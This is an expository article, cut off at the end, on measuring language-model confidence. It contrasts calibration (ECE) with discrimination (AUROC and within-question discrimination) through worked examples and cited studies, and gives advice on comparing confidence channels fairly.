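# Discrimination and calibration as tests of language-model confidence

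## What calibration and discrimination each measure

Large language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so researchers and developers look for a confidence score that indicates how far to trust each answer. The score can come from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, from a figure the model writes down on request, or from how often the model repeats an answer when asked the same question many times. These sources often disagree, so anyone who wants to act on a model's confidence has to choose one.

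A confidence score is well calibrated if its values match how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of answers with confidence 0.8 are correct. It discriminates well if it gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other, so which of two scores is better can depend on which property is measured.

### Channels, labels and the base rate

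A confidence channel is a way of getting a confidence score for a model's answer. Token confidence is the channel closest to the model's internal workings. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a probability given everything before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. Every extra token shrinks the product, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes this as length normalization. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a confidence of 0.68 by the product and 0.88 by the geometric mean, so even this channel's score depends on which measure the researcher chooses.

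Verbalized confidence is confidence written in a model's output, as a number ("80% sure") or a label ("highly likely"). It is available from any model that returns text, including commercial models whose vendors hide token probabilities.

Sampling agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many responses to each question and used a second language model to shorten each one to a canonical form, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They used the share of the most common answer as the confidence. If seven out of ten samples give Paris, the confidence is 0.7. With ten samples, the confidence can only be a multiple of 0.1.

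A model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is badly calibrated, or the reverse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ask evaluators to specify which of these channels each evaluation tests.

Testing a channel also requires a correctness label for each answer, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The label can come from a match with the reference answer in question answering, unit tests in programming, or a check of the final result in mathematics. Essays and other open-ended text are harder to label this way because many different responses can be acceptable. The base rate is the share of all answers with label 1. Two channels that score the same answers have the same base rate, even if their scores differ.

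### Calibration and ECE

The standard definition of calibration in machine learning comes from work on image and text classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a confidence score perfectly calibrated if, for every value *p* between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

If a model is calibrated, we expect 80 of every 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 to be right. No finite set of answers can confirm this at every confidence level, since a continuous score may never take the same value twice. Researchers therefore usually group answers of similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, points below it overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence.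 Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent a few answers or thousands.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number and weights each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *M* is the number of bins, |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. Zero is the best possible value.

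In an invented example small enough to compute by hand, a model gives 20 answers and 12 are right, so the base rate is 0.6. Two channels assign a confidence score to each answer. Channel V represents verbalized confidence and uses only two scores, 0.7 and 0.5. Channel T represents token confidence and scores every answer at 0.85 or higher.

| Channel | Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
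|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.70 | 10 | 7 | 0.700 | 0 | 0 |
| V | 0.50 | 10 | 5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 0.99 | 8 | 7 | 0.875 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| T | 0.95 | 6 | 4 | 0.667 | 0.283 | 0.085 |
| T | 0.85 | 6 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.683 | 0.205 |

Adding up the last column for each channel gives an ECE of 0 for V and 0.336 for T. On a reliability diagram both of V's points sit on the diagonal and all three of T's lie below it. (Ten answers per group would be far too few to establish the calibration of a real channel. The numbers are small so that the arithmetic stays visible.)

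The table gives each distinct value its own bin. Ten equal-width bins would put 0.99 and 0.95 together, but T's ECE would still be 0.336, because T is overconfident in both groups and the gaps add. When gaps point in opposite directions, a wide bin can hide them. For example, if a channel gives 0.92 to ten answers that are all right and 0.98 to ten answers of which nine are right, it is off by 0.08 in each group. In a single bin, however, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the ECE is zero. Binning schemes vary between papers. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width, while *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers.

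### Discrimination, and why neither property implies the other

Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a signal as discriminating if correct answers tend to receive higher scores than incorrect ones. Only the order of the scores matters, so a signal whose scores run from 0.90 to 0.91 can discriminate as well as one whose scores run from 0 to 1.

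If all 20 answers in the example are given a confidence of 0.6, they fall into one bin with mean confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6, so the ECE is zero. Yet every right answer has the same score as every wrong one. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same case, a constant 0.6 from a model that is right 60% of the time, to show that calibration does not imply discrimination. The example is awkward for ECE because anyone who knows the base rate can produce the constant without looking at the questions.

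Real models do not usually state the same confidence for every answer, but some come fairly close. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled stated confidences from three open-weight models on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5, and confidences were also concentrated at high values among wrong answers. The researchers then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that penalized the squared difference between stated confidence and correctness. ECE fell during training, so an evaluation that reported only ECE would have shown an improvement. But AUROC, the standard measure of how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, did not rise. On their account, the model shifted probability among a few favoured confidence values until its average confidence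 roughly matched its accuracy, but did not learn which of its answers were wrong.

Good discrimination does not imply good calibration either. An ideal score gives 1 to each of the 12 right answers and 0 to each of the 8 wrong ones. Replacing every value *p* with 0.9 + 0.1*p* leaves the right answers at 1 but raises the wrong ones to 0.9. Any cutoff between the two values still separates right answers from wrong ones without error. The ECE, however, rises from 0 to 0.36, because 40% of the answers now have a confidence of 0.9 and all of them are wrong. Applying any strictly increasing function to the scores preserves their ranking but can change their calibration in almost any way.

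*EpiCaR* (2026) likewise states that AUROC doesn't change with temperature, a number that divides a model's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. This is strictly true when the raw score concerns a single yes-or-no judgement. With three or more answer options, changing the temperature can change how questions rank by confidence, because the top option's probability also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options.

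Miscalibration of this kind occurs in practice. *Know When You're Wrong* tested several model families, measuring confidence by normalized output probabilities for classification tasks and by the model's evaluation of its own answer for generation tasks. Confidence separated correct from incorrect predictions well, but ECE was high. Some measures, such as the Brier score (the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness), depend on both properties, so a poor score alone does not show which one is at fault.

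### How the comparison came to rest on ECE

Weather forecasters and psychologists drew this distinction long before anyone applied it to language models. In forecasting, the constant 0.6 corresponds to "climatology", the long-run frequency of rain issued as the forecast every day. Slides from the International Verification Methods Workshop (2007) separate two questions about probability forecasts: whether events happen as often as the probabilities imply, and how well the forecasts distinguish events from non-events. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* found that rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service were relatively well calibrated but somewhat lacking in discrimination.

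Psychologists draw the same distinction when they study metacognition, a person's ability to judge their own thinking. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* gives the example of a participant who believes they remembered 75% of a list of face–name pairs and did remember 75%. That participant is calibrated, but may still not know which pairs they got wrong. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) warn that an ordinary correlation between confidence and accuracy, used to measure discrimination, is also affected by response biases. They review alternatives from signal detection theory, the field that AUROC comes from.

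The question arose in language-model research through chat training. A base model is trained only to predict the next token, which favors calibration. If the model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right 60% of the time, moving some of that probability to other answers could lower its training loss. Nakkiran and colleagues build a partly proven, partly conjectural theory on this observation. In their experiments, the sampling agreement of base models was well calibrated when the models answered directly, and instruction tuning by reinforcement learning broke that calibration.

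Earlier reports had suggested the same about token probabilities. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) includes a quick experiment on a model tuned with human preference ratings, which looked very miscalibrated at first. The suggested explanation was that such tuning concentrates a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. A single temperature adjustment corrected most of the miscalibration on several tasks. Tuning also does not always worsen calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions on sorting user requests by purpose. ECE worsened in five pairs and improved in three, falling from 0.173 to 0.066 for Qwen2.5-7B, though the confidence measure was only approximate.

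Reports that token probabilities were poorly calibrated still led researchers to look for other measures of confidence. Some asked the model to state its confidence, as Tian, Mitchell and colleagues did in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023). Since the complaint about token probabilities was poor calibration, ECE was the obvious test of a replacement, and it has often remained the main metric reported. For instance, Wang, Khalid and colleagues propose a score that combines token probabilities with the consistency of the model's reasoning in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026). They compare it with verbalized confidence by ECE in the main text and report AUROC in an appendix.

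Researchers disagree about which measure to prioritize. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want a calibration score reported with every benchmark result and consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it does not test whether the confidence numbers themselves are meaningful. Yona and colleagues recommend prioritizing discrimination when the aim is to reduce hallucinations, because removing errors requires knowing which answers are wrong. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* favors AUROC because stated numbers are often on the wrong scale and sampling agreement is coarse, so neither should be read literally as a probability. ECE may also fail to show which confidence signal is best. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), three channels had ECEs of 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, and the 95% interval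 for the difference between the best and worst included zero, although each channel was evaluated on a somewhat different set of questions.

V has a much lower ECE than T. But suppose a developer wants the model to withhold the answers it is likely to get wrong, and can use only one of the two channels to identify them. Withholding V's lower group would remove as many correct answers as wrong ones, even though V's numbers are exactly right. T's numbers are far too high, but withholding its lowest group would remove five wrong answers and only one correct one.

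## Setting up a fair comparison between channels

The comparison of V and T was simple because both channels scored the same 20 answers and used the same labels. With real models, a difference between two channels can also come from the answers, the grading or the prompt. An evaluator can rule out most of this before computing any metric:

1. Generate one answer to each question and save its exact text, along with the prompt that produced it.
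2. Grade each answer once and use that label for every channel.
3. Get a confidence score for that answer from every channel. For token confidence, record the full text that preceded the answer.
4. Count the answers for which each channel gave no usable score, and compare channels only on questions that all of them scored.
5. Set aside some labelled questions for recalibration (fitting a mapping from raw confidence to the probability of being correct) and leave them out of the final comparison.

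### One answer and one label

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, require the stated confidence, the token confidence and the correctness label to refer to the same model answer to the same question. An evaluator can easily break this rule, because question-answering data sets come with a reference answer, and the evaluator might compute the token probability of that reference instead of the model's own answer. When Kim and Kang did this on purpose, token confidence appeared to rank answers better, with average AUROC rising from 0.757 to 0.783. The reference answers received an average token confidence of 0.460 when the model had answered correctly and 0.105 when it had not. The improvement is spurious because the reference contains the solution, which a deployed system would not have.

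The sampling-agreement score for a saved answer is the share of samples that match it. If the saved answer is "Lyon", and seven of ten samples are "Paris" and three are "Lyon", the score is 0.3. Using 0.7, the share of the most common answer, would pair confidence in "Paris" with a label for whether "Lyon" is correct. An evaluator can instead let the sampling method choose its own answer, but the channels then have different base rates of correct answers, and a difference in results could reflect better answers or better confidence estimates.

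### Where to read the token probability

The token probability of an answer depends on the text before it, so the evaluator has to choose that text before measuring token confidence. Kim and Kang measured how much this choice matters, using five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four data sets (TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four subjects from MMLU). This gave 20 settings, each with 734 to 1,155 answers. They used a prompt from Tian and colleagues that requests a best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. The model wrote its answer after "Guess:" and its stated confidence after "Probability:".

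From then on, Kim and Kang kept each answer, its stated confidence and its label fixed. They gave each answer back to the model that wrote it, once after each of three different texts, and computed the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities each time. The table gives averages over the 20 settings.

| Confidence score | Text before the answer | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | Request for a guess and a probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
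| Token, bare context | Question and "Answer:", both in the user's turn | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token, "Answer:" slot | Question in the user's turn, "Answer:" in the model's turn | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token, generating prompt | Request for a guess and a probability, then "Guess:" | 0.308 | 0.757 |

On average, token confidence has the lower ECE in the bare context, but verbalized confidence has the higher AUROC. Under the prompt that produced the answers, token confidence is better on both metrics. An evaluator who used only the bare context would therefore report a conflict between calibration and discrimination that depends on where the token probabilities came from. Results also varied between settings. The better channel changed with the context in 8 of the 20 settings under ECE and in 8 under AUROC, counting only changes that the 95% intervals supported in both contexts.

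Switching from the bare context to the generating prompt turned underconfidence into overconfidence of about the same average size, so average ECE for token confidence stayed almost the same despite the large change in scores. The average token score rose from 0.149 to 0.732. Token confidence was below accuracy in 18 settings in the bare context and above accuracy in all 20 under the generating prompt.

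If the new context had only rescaled the scores by a strictly increasing function, the ranking of the answers would not have changed and AUROC would have stayed at 0.568. It rose to 0.757, so many right answers must have moved above wrong ones in the ranking. Token AUROC rose in all 20 settings.

Most of the change came from the instruction. With "Answer:" at the start of the model's turn, replacing the plain question with an instruction to give only a short guess, which does not mention confidence, raised token AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. A plausible explanation is that a chat model given a plain question tends to reply in a full sentence, so the probability of a short answer partly reflects how likely the model is to be brief. Kim and Kang's experiment does not establish this mechanism, but it does show that reporting "the prompt did not ask for confidence" is not enough, since two such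 prompts can favour different channels.

When a model scores its own answer to decide whether to give it, Kim and Kang recommend using the token probability under the prompt that produced the answer. A second set of answers, generated under the short-guess instruction, supports this advice. Their token AUROC was 0.775 under the prompt that generated them, 0.730 under the confidence prompt and 0.573 in the bare context.

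The shift also appeared in four larger models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. It was less consistent in base models, where token AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings. When models chose among lettered options, the AUROC gap between the channels changed by an average of just 0.043, and which channel was better never changed. Kim and Kang did not test closed models, long answers or models that reason before answering.

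When a question has lettered options, an evaluator can take the model's confidence to be the raw probability of the chosen letter, or divide that probability by the total for all valid letters. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, computed ECE both ways for 125 combinations of model, data set and prompt. The two values differed by 0.149 on average, although both often appear under the same name.

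Published comparisons do not always give these details. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 confidence methods from 12 studies and found that 11 stated the context of the probability-based score. Six of those 11 used a prompt without a request for confidence, and five used one with such a request. (The review was targeted, so these counts do not estimate how common each practice is.)

### Stated confidence in a supplied answer

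Kim and Kang also tested how far stated confidence depends on the answer itself. They placed a chosen answer after "Guess:" and had the model write only the probability. On average, the correct reference answer received only 0.056 more confidence than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The two received equal confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer received more in 22%. Obviously unsuitable answers did receive low confidence, with a reference answer taken from a different question receiving 0.183 on average.

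The wording of an answer also affected confidence. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the main form received 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative. When Kim and Kang used that alternative as the correct answer, plausible wrong answers received slightly more confidence than correct ones.

Verbalized confidence is still somewhat informative despite these results. The pairs came mostly from hard questions, on which the models' own accuracy was 0.236, and verbalized confidence still had an AUROC of 0.702 on the models' own answers. But that AUROC compares answers to different questions, while the supplied-answer test compares two answers to the same question. Together, they suggest that verbalized confidence reflects how hard a question seems more than whether a particular answer is right. Shortening or rewriting an answer before asking for confidence may change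 the score, so the model should rate the exact text scored through the other channels.

### Grading errors and answer length

Every metric assumes the correctness labels are true, but graders make mistakes. One grader that Karmakar and Chatterjee examined read only the first character of a multiple-choice response. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, responses began with words such as "The" or "Let", and the grader marked them incorrect. Average accuracy across five models on ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, appeared to fall from 0.80 to 0.14. Searching the same responses for the final answer gave 0.76. With the faulty labels, any channel that gave high scores would have looked badly overconfident.

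A reasonable change of grading rule can affect channels differently. Kim and Kang normally accepted an answer if it contained the reference or the reference contained it. On the three data sets other than TruthfulQA, requiring an exact match lowered average accuracy from 0.493 to 0.387. In the bare context, token confidence was mostly below accuracy and verbalized confidence mostly above it. The drop in accuracy therefore brought it closer to token confidence and further from verbalized confidence, and the ECE gap between the two channels changed by 0.181. Under the generating prompt, both channels were overconfident, so the gap changed by only 0.005.

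Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, analysed how such errors affect AUROC. Let *a* be the share of answers graded right that really are right, and *b* the share graded wrong that really are wrong. If grading errors are unrelated to confidence once we know whether an answer is truly right, their formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (a+b-1)\,(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5).$$

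With *a* and *b* both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and a true AUROC of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Both move towards 0.5, the value for random scores, but the better channel still has the higher AUROC if *a* + *b* is greater than 1. With a finite sample, noise can still reverse a small difference.

Grading errors that correlate with confidence are more serious because they can change how the channels rank. Answer length is the main example. Many evaluations grade answers with ROUGE-L F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference, and count scores above a threshold such as 0.5 as correct. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29 because five of its six words are not in the reference, so the grader marks it wrong. If token confidence is the product of the token probabilities, the longer answer also tends to get lower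 confidence. Token confidence then appears to have detected an error, although the answer's length caused both the low confidence and the wrong label.

In the worked example, T's lowest group has one right answer and five wrong ones. If the right answer is a long sentence that the grader marks wrong, all six answers appear wrong. This makes T look better at finding mistakes, though its scores have not changed.

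Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence methods with seven graders, on four models and four data sets, and found that the ranking of the methods depended on the grader. They also used answer length alone as a confidence score. It was competitive with the confidence methods under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when language models judged correctness. Evaluators can easily test for grader bias by adding answer length as a dummy channel. If length scores well, that does not prove the grader is biased, since long answers may really be wrong more often, but it is a reason to check some labels by hand.

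Language-model judges agreed best with human annotators on 450 answers in the same study. Santilli and colleagues recommend using them where possible, but warn that a judge's errors may correlate with confidence if the same model also supplies the confidence scores. A human check of the judge can be fairly small. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared its judge, GPT-4o, with two people and a second model on 200 sampled judgments. Krippendorff's alpha for correctness was 0.814, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

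An audit should also record whether the grader's errors were rejections of correct answers or acceptances of incorrect ones. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, people agreed with the automatic grader on 195 of 200 answers (97.5%). All five disagreements were correct mathematics answers that the grader had rejected because of their formatting, a pattern that the overall agreement rate does not show.

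### Missing scores

Verbalized confidence is missing when the model writes no number or writes one that the evaluator's program cannot find. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that how often this happens can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Mistral-7B gave usable confidence scores for less than 5% of responses on three of five data sets under one wording, but the rate reached 100% under others. They report the rate of usable scores separately for each model, data set and prompt because an average would hide the failure.

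The questions with missing scores are rarely a random sample. Kim and Kang's lowest rate of usable responses, 89.8%, came from one model on TruthfulQA, where long answers often reached the 32-token limit before the model could write its probability. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026), models gave a usable confidence estimate before answering in only 77.8% of cases. Most of the other responses ended before the model gave an estimate. On a separate development set, models often started solving the problem instead of stating a probability.

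In the worked example, suppose V had no usable score for four of the wrong answers, all in T's lowest group. Keeping only the questions that both channels scored leaves 16 answers, 12 of them right, so the base rate rises from 0.60 to 0.75. T's ECE falls from 0.336 to 0.208 because many of its most overconfident scores are gone. But its lowest group now has one right answer and one wrong one, so T looks much worse at finding errors.

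Comparing channels on the questions they share is better than scoring each on a different set. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* restricts its comparison to 842 matched questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares forecasts only on questions that both models answered, because replacing missing forecasts with zero, 0.5 or the model's average would bias the difference between the models in different ways.

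Results on the shared questions apply only to similar questions. The evaluator can still grade answers that have no confidence score, so accuracy is worth reporting separately for the kept and dropped questions. A large difference means that the results may not carry over to the full set. It also makes scores hard to compare between models because, as *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) notes, part of the Brier score depends on the base rate among the questions that have scores. A deployed system cannot drop questions that lack a score, so the developer has to decide in advance whether the system should answer them or abstain.

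### Labelled data for recalibration

If the comparison includes recalibrated scores, the evaluator needs separate labelled questions to fit the mapping. Replacing T's scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.85 with the accuracies of their groups (0.875, 0.667 and 0.167) would bring its ECE to zero on the same 20 answers. This is guaranteed because each score would equal its group's accuracy, so it isn't evidence of calibration on new answers. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* divided each set of 500 questions into 60% for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. All answers to the same question should stay in the same part of the split. Every channel should have the same chance to be recalibrated.

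The calibration questions must also use the same prompt as the final test. Kim and Kang fitted mappings from token confidence to the probability of being correct in one context and applied them to the same answers in another. When the mappings were fitted and used in the same context, the average Brier score was 0.196 in the bare context and 0.170 under the generating prompt. With isotonic regression, a common fitting method, swapping the mappings raised both scores to about 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 from giving every answer a confidence of 0.5.

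## Testing the ranking with AUROC

Once every channel has scored the same graded answers, we can ask how well each one ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs won} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{pairs tied}}{n_R \, n_W}$$

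Here *n*ᴿ and *n*ᵂ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. Each pair consists of one right and one wrong answer, and it counts as a win for the channel if the right answer has the higher confidence. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores average 0.5. A value below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to get higher confidence than right ones.

### Counting pairs in the worked example

The 12 right and 8 wrong answers form 96 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Channel V gave 0.7 to seven right and three wrong answers, and 0.5 to the other five right and five wrong ones. The right answer has the higher score in 7 × 5 = 35 pairs, which count as wins. The scores are equal in 7 × 3 + 5 × 5 = 46 pairs, which are ties. The wrong answer has the higher score in the remaining 15 pairs, which are losses.

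| Channel | Won | Tied | Lost | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 35 | 46 | 15 | (35 + 23) / 96 = 0.604 |
| T | 69 | 20 | 7 | (69 + 10) / 96 = 0.823 |

T's ECE was 0.336 and V's was 0, but T ranks the answers much better.

The rule for ties matters most for channels with few distinct values. V would score 0.365 and appear worse than chance if ties counted as losses, but would score 0.844 if they counted as wins. T would range only from 0.719 to 0.927. Verbalized confidence and sampling agreement tend to produce many ties, so an evaluator should check how the software treats them.

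The same number is the area under a curve. For each possible threshold, the curve plots the share of right answers at or above it (vertical axis) against the share of wrong answers at or above it (horizontal axis). T's curve starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is too high for any answer to pass. It goes to (0.125, 0.583) at a threshold of 0.99, to (0.375, 0.917) at 0.95 and to (1, 1) at 0.85. The areas under the three segments are 0.036, 0.188 and 0.599, which add up to 0.823.

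The two definitions agree because each wrong answer adds a strip of width 1/8 to the area, and the strip's height is the share of right answers ranked above that wrong answer. When right and wrong answers share a score, the curve rises diagonally across the strip, so the tied right answers contribute half their height.

### What AUROC leaves out

Rescaling confidence scores leaves AUROC unchanged only if the same rescaling is applied to every answer, which isn't always the case for published scores.

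In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) studied two models that return a probability for each option in a list supplied by the user. One of them, Jev, reports its confidence as (*kc* − 1)/(*k* − 1), where *c* is the top option's probability and *k* is the number of options. This ranks answers exactly as *c* does if every question has the same number of options, but may not if the number varies. For example, a top probability of 0.7 with two options becomes 0.40, while 0.6 with ten options becomes 0.56, so the two answers swap places.

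The other model, Laya, bases its "confidence" output on entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over all the options. With three or more options, using this score instead of the top probability can also change the ranking. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have the higher top value, but 0.55, 0.45 and 0 have lower entropy and therefore higher "confidence". An AUROC for "the model's confidence" is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator says which score was used.

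AUROC also averages over all thresholds, although a deployed system uses one. Two channels can have the same AUROC and put their mistakes in very different places. Suppose that two new channels rank the 20 answers as follows, from highest confidence to lowest:

- Channel A: 1 wrong, 12 right, 7 wrong.
- Channel B: 9 right, 4 wrong, 3 right, 4 wrong.

Channels A and B each misorder 12 of the 96 pairs of correct and wrong answers, so both have an AUROC of 0.875. If the system gives only its nine most confident answers, there are no errors with B and one with A. If it gives the top 13, there is still one error with A but there are four with B. Which channel is better therefore depends on how many questions the system has to answer.

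AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate. If each wrong answer in the example appeared ten times, T would still score 0.823, because the same fraction of the wrong answers would fall at each confidence level. But its top group would change from seven right answers and one wrong to seven right and ten wrong. A high AUROC means that confidence helps to sort right answers from wrong ones, but the answers at the top can still be unreliable.

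### Pooling easy and hard questions

Combining several data sets can produce a high AUROC even when the confidence scores cannot rank the answers within any of them. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.9 to each of its answers to 100 easy questions and gets 90 right. It gives 0.3 to each of its answers to 100 hard questions and gets 30 right. Every pair within a data set is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5 in each. Over all 200 answers, AUROC is about 0.81, because the scores separate the easy questions from the hard ones.

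Pooling the data sets gives 120 right and 80 wrong answers, or 9,600 pairs. In 6,300 pairs, the right answer is from the easy set and the wrong one is from the hard set, so the right answer has the higher score. In 300 pairs, the sets are reversed and the wrong answer has the higher score. The other 3,000 pairs are ties within a data set, and each counts as half. The pooled AUROC is therefore (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600 = 0.81. The channel is also perfectly calibrated, so it does well on both tests even though its score only identifies the data set.

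This signal is sometimes what a developer needs. If a system will receive the same mixture of questions and can send some to a person, it makes sense to send the hard ones, and the 0.81 fairly describes how well confidence sorts the incoming questions. The figure is misleading if the deployed system will receive only one of the two kinds, or if someone takes it as evidence that the model can identify its wrong answers. It also depends on the mixture, so adding a very easy data set to a benchmark can raise the AUROC without any change to the channel.

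Pooling can also hide good discrimination. Suppose confidence is 0.6 for right answers and 0.5 for wrong ones in the easy set, and 0.9 and 0.8 in the hard set. The ranking is perfect within each set, but the pooled AUROC is 0.34 because in 6,300 pairs a right answer from the easy set ranks below a wrong answer from the hard set. Recalibrating each data set separately would fix this, but it would not help in the first case, where confidence is constant within each set.

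A simple check is to use the accuracy on each data set, measured on separate questions, as the confidence score for every answer in it, and treat these scores as an extra channel. If another channel's AUROC is no higher, that AUROC is not evidence that the channel carries information about individual answers. Another option is to compute AUROC separately for each data set and average the results, as *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* does for its 17 tasks. This removes the effect of differences between tasks, but each task still contains easier and harder questions.

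### Ranking several answers to one question

The purest way to remove question difficulty is to compare answers to the same question. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, call this within-question discrimination. They sample 30 responses to each question, form every pair of a right and a wrong response to that question, and compute the share of pairs in which the right response has the higher confidence:

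$$\mathrm{WQD} = \frac{\sum_q \text{pairs won on question } q}{\sum_q n_R(q)\, n_W(q)}$$

A question contributes no pairs if all 30 responses are right or all are wrong. A question with 15 right and 15 wrong responses contributes 225 pairs, while one with 29 right and one wrong contributes 29, so the measure gives the most weight to questions where the responses are most evenly split between right and wrong.

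Their example shows how much this can differ from the ordinary AUROC. A model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones right 5% of the time, and each answer has a matching confidence of 0.95 or 0.05. The confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its pooled AUROC is 0.95 when there are equal numbers of easy and hard questions. But the confidence cannot help choose between two answers to the same question, because it is always the same for both.

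A common way to improve accuracy is to sample several responses and take the majority answer. Taubenfeld and colleagues instead weight each vote by the model's confidence in that response. In their illustration, a model choosing between two answers is right 60% of the time, and majority voting needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy. If right answers carried twice the weight of wrong ones, fewer than 10 samples would be enough.

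They compared four confidence scores on nine open-weight models and four reasoning data sets. Two were verbalized scores, one given as 0 or 1 and the other as a number from 0 to 100. The third was the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response. The fourth, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the token "1" when asked to rate its response as 0 or 1. The ECE and Brier scores below were computed after temperature scaling. The "Samples saved" column gives the share of samples saved by using weighted voting with ten responses instead of a majority vote with enough responses to reach the same accuracy.

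| Confidence score | WQD | Samples saved | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized, 0 or 1 | 52.2% | 10% | 0.005 | 0.187 |
| Verbalized, 0–100 | 56.1% | 30% | 0.046 | 0.173 |
| Token probability of response | 59.0% | 31% | 0.090 | 0.192 |
| P(True) | 62.3% | 46% | 0.030 | 0.182 |

The score with the best ECE was the least useful for voting, and its WQD was barely above chance. The order by WQD matches the order by samples saved. With only four scores this is suggestive rather than strong evidence that WQD predicts success at voting in general, but the mechanism is clear, since voting only ever compares responses to the same question. (The printed formula gives ties no credit. A score with two values produces many ties, so 52.2% suggests that the actual computation counted them as half.)

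Even the best score here ranked the right answer above the wrong one in only 62% of pairs. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) had already reported that models are weak at this task, finding no statistically significant evidence in 54 of 56 experiments that they were better at picking out the best of their own answers than at generating a right answer. That result is compatible with some ability to discriminate, and the weighted votes show that a small advantage helps when it applies to every sample. The result also fits Kim and Kang's finding that stated confidence often fails to separate a right answer from a plausible wrong one.

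Ordinary AUROC on a realistic mixture of questions is the more suitable test for a system that gives one answer per question and decides whether to show it, while WQD is better for one that generates several candidates and has to pick one.

### The rarer class limits precision

An AUROC computed from a few hundred answers can be much less precise than the sample size suggests. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, give a widely used approximation to its standard error. If *A* is the AUROC,

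$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_R-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_W-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_R\,n_W}$$

$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

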